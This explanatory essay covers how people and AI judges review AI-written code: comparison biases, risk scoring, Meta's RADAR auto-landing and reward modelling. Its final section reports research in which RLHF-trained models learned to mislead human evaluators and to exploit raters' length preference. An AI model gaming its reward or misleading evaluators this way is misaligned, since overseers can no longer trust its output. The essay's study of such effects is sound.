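The effect of a review comment seems to depend on the kind of bug it points out. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed a change, some of them with an existing comment about one bug. Those who saw a comment about a missing check for empty values, which reviewers don't normally look for, were more likely to find another bug of the same kind and were not measurably worse at finding other kinds. A comment about a familiar kind of bug made no clear difference.

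The results of the two experiments can both be right. The single comment in Spadini and colleagues' study reminded people of something to look for, whereas Tufano and colleagues gave people a whole draft review, with almost nine issues on average, which may have made them feel that most of the work was done. This would support Tufano and colleagues' advice to show the AI's comments only after reviewers have written their own. They did not test that order, and it would not save time, but reviewers would still search for issues independently.

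With a better AI reviewer, one that identifies 72% of the bugs, a person who only confirms its comments may still catch more bugs than they would by reviewing alone. But the bugs they miss will more often be ones that require knowledge of the wider project, where the person could have helped most. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for studies that compare human, AI and combined reviews, and that measure whether AI support helps people focus on important problems or makes their reviews shallower.

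Zhong and colleagues found that people in everyday projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Adopted AI suggestions were followed by larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human ones. Over 95% of the agents' comments were about improving code or detecting defects, while human reviewers also asked questions, discussed tests and shared knowledge. People may not have read each AI suggestion carefully before rejecting it, and a long series of unhelpful comments could lead them to skip a good one.

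An AI reviewer may also change who takes part. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined open-source projects that adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer. Contributors submitted more pull requests for the first few months, but then fewer than in the comparison group. More of the pull requests came from automated agents, and projects merged a smaller share of those. The study's explanation is that contributors see an AI reviewer as a sign that they can delegate their own part too. This is plausible, but pull request data don't record contributors' motives.

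### AI verdicts on plausible but wrong patches

Some teams also let an AI reviewer give a verdict on each change. The value of this second verdict depends on how many faults it catches that the tests missed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this with 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for coding agents, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

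Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project, run commands and write their own tests. They accepted these shares of the wrong patches:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

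The models rarely rejected correct patches. Opus rejected two of the 35 at every setting, and Haiku did worst, rejecting seven at medium effort. Opus's d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells good changes from bad, rose from 1.13 at low effort to 1.69 at high effort. The extra effort therefore made Opus better at judging patches, not merely more likely to reject them.

Even the best setting let through nearly half the wrong patches. Suppose one in six incoming patches is wrong, roughly the rate among Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests. Accepting only the patches that Opus approves at high effort would reduce the share of wrong patches to one in 11, which is a useful improvement.

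Someone who sees only the verdict also can't tell how closely the patch was examined. At low effort, Opus reviewed 18 patches with no recorded reasoning before its answer. It passed all 18, and six of them were wrong.

The true failure rate may be lower, because some of the strict tests check behaviour that the original request may not have required. A model reviewed each wrong patch and rated the tested behaviour as clearly required by the request in six cases, not required in 32, and unclear in 14. The other three had no failing test to judge. Excluding the 32 leaves only 23 wrong patches, too few to establish that high effort is better than low.

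### Risk scores and the changes people read

A risk score is a prediction about a group of similar changes. Meta's Diff Risk Score uses machine learning to estimate how likely a change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and thereby catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% then contain the other 40%. Compared with an average change, the likelihood of an incident is

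flagged: 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 times as high

unflagged: 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44 times as high

So an unflagged change still carries almost half the average risk. The score also measures only the risk of incidents, not correctness in general. The duplicate function in the Haiven project would probably never have caused an incident, so a low score for that change could have been accurate without helping a reviewer who cared about duplication.

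Risk scores can direct a reviewer's attention. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) used workshops with 17 practitioners to design such a tool, and seven of the practitioners returned to sketch solutions. When participants sorted the problems of reviewing AI-written changes, trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". One complaint was that AI tools present all parts of a change as equally certain.

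In the resulting workflow, the reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, then looks at single files, and then at short passages of code. Risk marks on files and lines show where to look more closely. The design also includes a guided walk-through, an automated judge, and a "security cage", which addresses the worry that an agent may run commands or alter files as a side effect.

Heander and colleagues then showed practitioners an animated demonstration and surveyed them. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because these appeared to come from language models. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the design to reduce their overall effort, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of deciding what to trust. About a third had taken part in the workshops, which may have made them more favourable. Nobody used the tool to look for defects, so its effect on the catch rate is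 unknown. Incorrect risk marks could draw attention away from a defect, as an AI reviewer's comments can.

Meta also uses risk scores to decide whether anyone needs to review a change at all. Its system, RADAR, can land a change, meaning add it to the company's code, without a human reviewer. A change written by an AI agent has to pass several stages:

- Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as open-source projects and code subject to financial reporting controls. Each set of instructions that Meta gives its agents for a recurring task also needs a good record, including no incidents in the past 60 days.
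- The risk score has to be low enough. In some parts of the company, the change must be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from a trusted set of instructions.
- An AI reviewer has to place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
- The change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

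The default is stricter for changes written by people, and only the safest 5% qualify. Some of these get a human review after they land, and others get none. Some mechanical edits skip the AI reviewer because people have already approved the program that makes them.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720. Developers later reverted (undid) RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth. These figures don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place. An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be:

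| | Incidents with human review | Incidents with automated review of easy changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 easy changes | 5 | 10 |
| 100,000 hard changes | 500 | 500 |

Here, automation doubles the number of incidents among the easy changes, from 5 to 10. Meta could still truthfully report that automatically reviewed changes cause incidents at one fiftieth the rate of the others (10 against 500). For a fair comparison, Meta would have to send some eligible changes to human reviewers at random and compare their incident rate with that of the automatically reviewed ones.

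Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is "not a causal estimate". They add that experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This evidence is more relevant, though the experts were judging with hindsight what a hypothetical reviewer would have done.

The published rates are also calculated over all reviewed changes, including the 38% that RADAR did not land itself. If none of those ever landed, the rates among landed changes would be about 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would then still be only about one thirtieth of the rate for other changes.

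Meta later relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% and reports no sign of harm. But the revert and incident figures cover all RADAR-reviewed changes. Separate figures for the newly admitted changes would be a better test, because those were the riskiest that RADAR had accepted.

The reported time savings are also hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took over 330% longer. The median time that changes spent waiting for review and under review was 35% lower, but this also compares easier changes with harder ones. The strongest argument for RADAR is that reviewers' time is limited, so leaving easy changes to software frees people to read the difficult ones. Adams and colleagues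 don't report whether reviewers used the time this way.

### What reviewers accept as evidence

Many reviewers say that a pass mark is not enough when AI wrote the change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about changes by people and changes by AI. (These are probably the same respondents as in the team's study of reviewability, so the two papers are not independent evidence.) Respondents chose what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it, and what they usually do when they run out of time to verify one part:

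| | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough to approve** | | |
| Their own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation from the person responsible | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **When one part remains uncertain** | | |
| Block the change until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
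| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

When asked how they verify complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect tests for AI-written changes, compared with 52.1% for human-written ones. However, they less often treat tests as sufficient for AI-written changes. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." This caution makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, because a misunderstanding of the request can then appear in both the code and the tests.

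These answers are self-reported, and about half the respondents gave the same answer on evidence for both kinds of change. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept edits labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect edits when the code was more complex.

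A reviewer's own reasoning is also limited by the cases they think of. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment tested a plausible risk and still missed the defect.

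## Choosing between alternatives shown side by side

A second solution to the same task can alert a reviewer to something they would not have thought to check. In the Haiven example, four of the six runs duplicated an existing function. A reviewer who compared two random runs would have had a 53% chance of seeing one that reused the function and one that duplicated it, which would have been a strong hint. But there was also a 40% chance that both runs duplicated it, in which case comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

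In a side-by-side comparison, someone judges two or more answers to the same request together, whereas the two columns of a diff show old and new versions. Reviewers use these comparisons to choose between several attempts at a change, made by one or more agents. AI developers also ask raters to pick the better of two answers, then use the choices to rank or train models. Raters only have to pick the better answer, but a reviewer also has to decide whether it is good enough to accept.

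### Why comparing is easier than scoring

Some qualities are hard to score in isolation. Suppose an agent builds a report page that loads in 340 milliseconds. A reviewer who doesn't know the project may not know whether that is fast. If another attempt loads in 90 milliseconds, the reviewer can see that the first page could be faster.

Psychologists call judging options together "joint evaluation" and judging them one at a time "separate evaluation". Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who would be using a language called KY. Some students saw two candidates and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

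| | 70 KY programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | 10 KY programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates seen | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate seen | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a good grade was but not whether 70 programs was a lot, so those who saw only one candidate relied mostly on the grade. Students who saw both could tell that one had seven times as much experience.

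Reviewers can also get this context without seeing a second option. Hsee and colleagues describe a similar experiment with two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. People who saw only one player offered more if it was the one that held more discs, while people who saw both offered more for the one with less distortion. When the experimenter told participants the usual range of distortion, both groups offered more for the player with less distortion. A review tool that showed the usual loading time for the project's pages might therefore give much of the benefit of a second attempt.

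Separate evaluation can even make people prefer an option that is plainly worse. For Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, students priced a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware, or a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. Students who saw one set offered $32.69 for the smaller and $23.25 for the larger. Those who saw both offered $29.70 and $32.03. (Broken saucers do no harm in a cupboard. Broken code can, so a reviewer might have good reason to prefer the smaller set.)

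SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) describes a replication with 403 people. The preference for less in separate evaluation appeared in all three of the repeated studies whose results it lists, though in one the effect was less than half its original size. The evidence that people prefer more in joint evaluation was weaker. This matters for side-by-side review, which depends on people recognising the better option when they see both.

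Comparing options side by side can also mislead when the eventual user will see only one. In Hsee's example, a critic compares two versions of a novel and recommends the one that readers, who will never see the other, would have enjoyed less. A reviewer choosing between an agent's two drafts of an error message could make the same mistake. Comparing the drafts may also lead the reviewer to overestimate how much the difference matters. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* lists one replication of this effect, with mixed results. People who compared options overestimated how much happier they would be with larger book sales, but they did not make this error for differences in kind.

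### Why a shared defect cancels out

The Bradley-Terry model turns choices between pairs into a quality score for each alternative. If A and B have qualities a and b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp is the exponential function. The public website Chatbot Arena uses this model to rank AI models from people's votes, and most of the systems that learn from human preferences also use it, according to Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*.

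Now suppose A and B have the same defect, which lowers the quality of each by c. The probability becomes

exp(a − c) / (exp(a − c) + exp(b − c))

Since exp(a − c) = exp(a) × exp(−c), every term contains the factor exp(−c), which cancels and leaves exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), as before. The choice depends only on the difference between the two qualities, which a shared defect doesn't change.

Reviewers comparing two patches side by side can pick a winner even when both are unusable. Suppose two patches add a button to the billing system for deleting invoices. Neither checks whether the user has permission, so any customer can delete another customer's invoices. Patch A is tidier. Without the defect, A would have a quality of 2 and B a quality of 1 (invented numbers), and reviewers would choose A 73% of the time. If the missing check lowers each quality by 5, to −3 and −4, reviewers still choose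 A 73% of the time because the difference is still 1.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice the defect and mind it equally in both patches, but they may not notice it at all. *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice* (Dhar and Sherman, 1996) summarises research in which people ignored the features that options shared and gave more weight to those that differed. A missing check is especially easy to overlook because neither patch contains a line to draw attention to it.

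People may also express strong preferences between nearly identical alternatives. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were more one-sided than expected from the models' overall scores. Excluding ties, a version expected to win 70% of votes would typically win about 76%. They attribute this to people judging near-copies on the few details that differ. Voters also called a tie more often for such pairs (44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models).

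Two attempts by one agent are often near-copies too. If this also happens with patches, a reviewer might clearly prefer the tidier one, but the strength of that preference would not indicate whether either patch was safe.

### Ways to reject both

The simplest remedy is a "reject both" option. In the invoice example, we can treat rejection as a third alternative with a quality of 0, the lowest that the reviewer would accept. The chance of choosing each alternative is then its exponential divided by the sum of all three. Another remedy is to compare a patch with a known-good reference, such as the product's existing button for deleting price quotes, which does check permission. Suppose the reference has a quality of 1:

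| | Neither patch has the defect | Both patches have the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: A chosen | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| With "reject both": A chosen | 66.5% | 4.7% |
| With "reject both": B chosen | 24.5% | 1.7% |
| With "reject both": neither chosen | 9.0% | 93.6% |
| A compared with the reference: A chosen | 73.1% | 1.8% |

A "reject both" option works only if the reviewer recognises the problem. Someone who doesn't think about permissions has no reason to reject two patches that lack a permission check. A reference can also help here, because the reviewer can see that it contains a permission check and the patch beside it doesn't.

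The third remedy is to check each patch against the requirements before comparing the two. For example, the reviewer asks whether a customer can delete someone else's invoice, finds that both patches allow it, and sends both back. Checking the patches separately loses little, since Hsee and colleagues point out that yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a vase is broken, are usually easy to judge alone. The reviewer can then use the comparison for qualities that are hard to score, such as tidiness. But this check catches the invoice problem only if the requirements cover permissions, which whoever writes them may forget to include.

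If an AI model checks the requirements, adding another model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared AI judges that score work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, even when set to high effort.

Chatbot Arena has long offered voters a "both are bad" button, and its records show that people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models whose versions had not changed. For 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same network address, so new voters alone don't explain the increase. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024.

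The records don't include the text of the questions, so harder questions might explain part of the rise. But the rise persisted after Chen and colleagues controlled for difficulty and language, and it also appeared among easy questions in English. When they used votes on other unchanged models to correct for the shift, the average rise fell from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. A known-good reference can therefore also show whether the work has become worse or the reviewers stricter.

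Even when raters can reject both answers, their rejections may not count in the final ranking. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) leaves ties and "both bad" votes out of its main analysis, which removes 27.5% to 38.0% of each set of votes. This is reasonable for finding out which model people prefer, but the result can't show whether they found its answers acceptable. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human ratings for training models, reserve "Neither response is valid" for egregious problems, so raters still have to choose when both answers could merely be improved.

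### Attempts that fail together

Asking for more attempts helps only if they don't all contain the same mistake. Suppose an agent omits the permission check in 30% of attempts. If the omissions are independent, three attempts will all lack the check in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases. Now suppose the agent omits it 90% of the time in a quarter of tasks, perhaps because the request never mentions permissions, and 10% of the time in the rest. The average is still 30%, but the chance that all three attempts lack the check is

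0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 18.3%

which is nearly seven times as high. In those cases, the reviewer has no good patch to choose.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors were more closely related when the models came from the same developer, shared an underlying design or were individually more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The study tested forecasts rather than code changes, and some of the models are old, so the figure may not apply to current coding agents. Still, using agents from different companies is probably a weaker safeguard than it seems.

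Reviewers may also take agreement between attempts as a sign that the attempts are correct. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using an early version of GitHub's code-completion tool, found that participants seemed to take repeated suggestions as evidence of the tool's confidence. Agreement is not evidence of correctness if it comes from a flaw common to all the attempts.

### How people use several alternatives

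The Copilot users in that study could open a pane with many suggestions, but they didn't always pick just one. Several took useful fragments from different suggestions, and one user combined parts of more than one. This can produce better code than any single suggestion, but the result is a new program that neither the tool nor the programmer has tested.

Some interfaces show alternatives for only part of the work. *HiLDe* (2025) describes a tool that highlights decision points in generated code and offers other ways to continue from each. Participants wrote significantly safer code with it, although they hadn't been told to prioritise security. One noticed a highlighted database command, opened the alternatives and recognised a version that would close the connection automatically. The instructions behind the tool steered it towards security decisions, so the study didn't test the effect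 of showing alternatives alone. The result suggests that choosing which alternatives to show can help programmers notice problems they weren't looking for.

With complete patches, people weigh safety against readability. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed participants two AI-written fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. They had to choose one. The 93 participants with usable responses, 79 of them students, gave these reasons for their 372 choices, sometimes more than one at a time:

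| Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Security | 45% |
| Easier to understand | 36% |
| Better handling of errors and unusual inputs, or preserving existing behaviour | 31% |
| Easier to maintain | 20% |

When a participant rated one patch a point higher than the other for preserving existing behaviour, the odds of choosing it rose by a factor of 2.6. But participants were rating what they believed about the patches. Iannone and colleagues used only patches that passed the relevant tests and appeared correct on manual inspection, so the experiment can't show how often people would choose an insecure patch because it was easier to read.

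Comparing whole sessions takes more reading, so interfaces condense them. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), coding agents each continued part of a participant's earlier session, with a simulated user sending the replies, and the participant then ranked the agents. The interface hid the agents' names and showed a short summary of each turn, with the full text available on request. The summaries make ranking practical, but like condensed traces, they can hide a defect that the sessions share.

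Developers may also supervise several agents while they work. The questionnaire for *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for this, covers how many sessions developers could comfortably supervise and whether the tool improved their confidence. These are sensible questions about workload, but the answers can't replace a catch rate, and the third Magentic-UI study gave good reason not to rely on confidence.

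### Order, length and tone: human raters

The order of the alternatives seems to have only a small effect on people's judgments. Iannone and colleagues varied which patch appeared on the left. When a participant had rated both patches equally, the estimated odds of choosing the one on the right were 1.02 to 1, almost even, with an uncertainty of about seven percentage points in either direction. This estimate would miss any effect of position on the ratings themselves. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken conversations with AI models, also found only a minimal effect of position on human raters.

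In the *Grounded Copilot* study, participants assumed that the tool had ranked its list of suggestions and that the top one was closest to what they wanted. A reviewer who sees five attempts labelled 1 to 5 could easily make the same assumption.

Length has a larger effect. *MTalk-Bench* reports a bias of 12.9% towards longer responses among human raters. Some of this bias may be justified, because a longer response can contain more useful information. However, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that developers using a chatbot for programming preferred shorter explanations of code.

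A confident tone makes errors harder to find. In an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people judged AI explanations that used the same reasoning in different tones. Confident wording reduced the odds that they would detect an error by about 39%, enough to lower a detection rate of 50% to 38%. The effect was strongest when the explanation left something out. Confident wording did not measurably change how much people trusted the explanation or agreed with it, so they may not have noticed its effect on them. The experiment did not test pairs of patches, but an agent can describe its patch just as confidently.

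People also respond to who they think wrote the work. After each choice, Iannone and colleagues told participants that one patch came from a person and the other from an AI model, and let them choose again. Participants tended to switch to the patch labeled as human, although AI models had written both. Such labels had no detectable effect in Singh and colleagues' experiment, possibly because those developers were deciding whether to accept an edit, while Iannone's participants had two acceptable patches and needed some way to choose between them.

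### Order, length and style: AI judges

AI models often compare alternatives in place of people, and order can affect them much more than it affects people. The standard test is to show a judge the same pair twice with the positions swapped. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a group of AI judges comparing answers in English chose whichever came first in both orders in an average of 18.9% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 2.2%. They were consistent in only 60.3%.

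Other judges favour the second position. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries of texts and counted how often each chose the same position after a swap:

| Judge | Chose the first position both times | Chose the second position both times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |

Because the direction and size of the bias vary so much, a correction measured on one judge can't safely be applied to another.

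An evaluator that favours one position can look accurate if the test always puts the right answer there. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that appeared to match human preferences 94.9% of the time in a test that always showed the preferred reply first. When the researchers swapped the replies, they found that in 75.8% of pairs the evaluator favoured whichever came first.

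Many AI judges also favour longer responses more than people do. In the *PRIMEAPE* tests, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 percentage points more than human raters did, but two small models favoured them by about 2 points less. Mittal, Shar and colleagues found that AI judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones.

Despite these biases, AI judges that compare two answers directly can find real differences that separate scoring misses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested one judge on the same pairs of answers using separate scoring and direct comparison. The judge gave equal scores in 59.8% of pairs but called a tie in only 3.9% when comparing them. Its decisions were right 60.5% of the time with separate scores and 80.6% with comparisons. *WebDevJudge* (2025) also found that comparison worked better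 than separate grading when AI models judged web applications.

The same readiness to choose causes trouble when the alternatives differ little. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 on a 10-point scale. It still picked winners when comparing the answers directly, but its picks often changed when the test was repeated. Irrelevant features can also decide a close comparison. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that adding such features to answers changed AI judges' preferences in about 35% of comparisons, but changed only 9% of scores when the judges rated each answer separately.

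### Whether the corrections work

Swapping the order and keeping only consistent verdicts removes most of the effect of position, but it leaves fewer verdicts. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model choose the best of several images for each of 300 prompts. The model picked the first image in 44.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for an even spread. Keeping only the prompts on which it made the same choice in every order raised its advantage over random selection from 0.047 to 0.123, but excluded 54% of the prompts. Replacing the letters on the images with meaningless codes did not remove the bias.

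A consistent verdict can still be wrong. In Mittal, Shar and colleagues' tests on code edits, GPT-5 agreed with the developer's choice 40.8% of the time when inconsistent verdicts counted as errors. Among its consistent verdicts, agreement was 53.4%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. People also disagreed with the developer. The majority of a separate group of annotators agreed with the developer's choice on only 66.7% of a sample of 30 edits.

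Randomising the order is cheaper, because each pair needs only one verdict. *Copilot Arena* (2025) does this for developers, who see two code completions, one above the other, and can take either or neither. Over many choices, the advantage of a position then falls equally on both models. Suppose a rater would choose the better answer 80% of the time but picks the first one without thinking in a fifth of comparisons. With a random order, the better answer wins

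0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 74%

of the time. The ranking is still right, though the margin is smaller. Randomising does nothing for a reviewer making one decision, who sees only one order.

Hiding authorship prevents people from favouring an answer because of the name attached to it, and Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. This is less reliable with AI judges, because a model may recognise its own style without a name. *UDA* (2025) shows that some models rate their own answers higher than other judges do, while others rate them lower. It also cites evidence that smaller models favour their own answers more when they see real names.

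Style adjustment estimates how much raters reward length and formatting, then removes that amount from the ranking. In its simplest form, it adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = a − b + w × (length of A − length of B)

Here w is the estimated reward for extra length, and a and b are the qualities that remain after accounting for it. Chatbot Arena's version also accounts for formatting. As Bakshi and colleagues note, the adjustment shifts the models' scores, but the new ranking is not necessarily more accurate. If a patch is longer because it includes the permission check, removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for the check. The adjustment is therefore most useful when it can be tested against an independent measure, such as the number of hidden defects.

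### Training on flawed comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer. They then train the AI model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The AI model can learn to exploit any consistent mistake in the raters' choices.

Inconsistent choices are less dangerous. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. If each person had an underlying favourite and chose it with probability p on each occasion, then

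p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. Enough choices of this kind would still reveal the favourite, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. The researchers used only the pairs that raters had called "much better" for testing, since those choices were more consistent.

Raters' preference for longer answers doesn't average out over many comparisons. Suppose they choose the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. The AI model can gain this small amount on almost every question by writing more, which may be easier than finding a better answer.

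In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions and write programs using an imperfect reward, and found that people approved wrong answers more often after the training. In a control experiment that rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, the models were correct more often, and people's approval of wrong answers increased much less. People evaluating the programs became more confident and better calibrated, while those evaluating the answers often chose "unsure" because the explanations were unconvincing.

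The control experiment is good evidence that the flawed reward caused much of the problem, but its remedy requires knowing which answers are correct. For code, automated tests can provide some of that knowledge. But tests miss faults too, so training an agent to pass them can reward a faulty patch.

More recent research points to a trade-off between comparisons and separate scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* warns that a model can learn to include features that appeal to an AI judge, and finds that separate scores are harder to manipulate this way. But Chen and colleagues show that absolute verdicts drift over time, so a "both are bad" label from 2023 may not mean the same as one from 2024. They recommend recording the date of each verdict and having people judge fixed reference pairs in the same period.

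Neither randomising the order nor adjusting for style adds information about a defect that every alternative shares. If both patches in a training pair lack the permission check, choosing the tidier one teaches the reward model to favour tidiness but not permission checks. To learn that the check matters, the model needs some pairs in which only one patch has it, or a separate label marking both patches as unacceptable.
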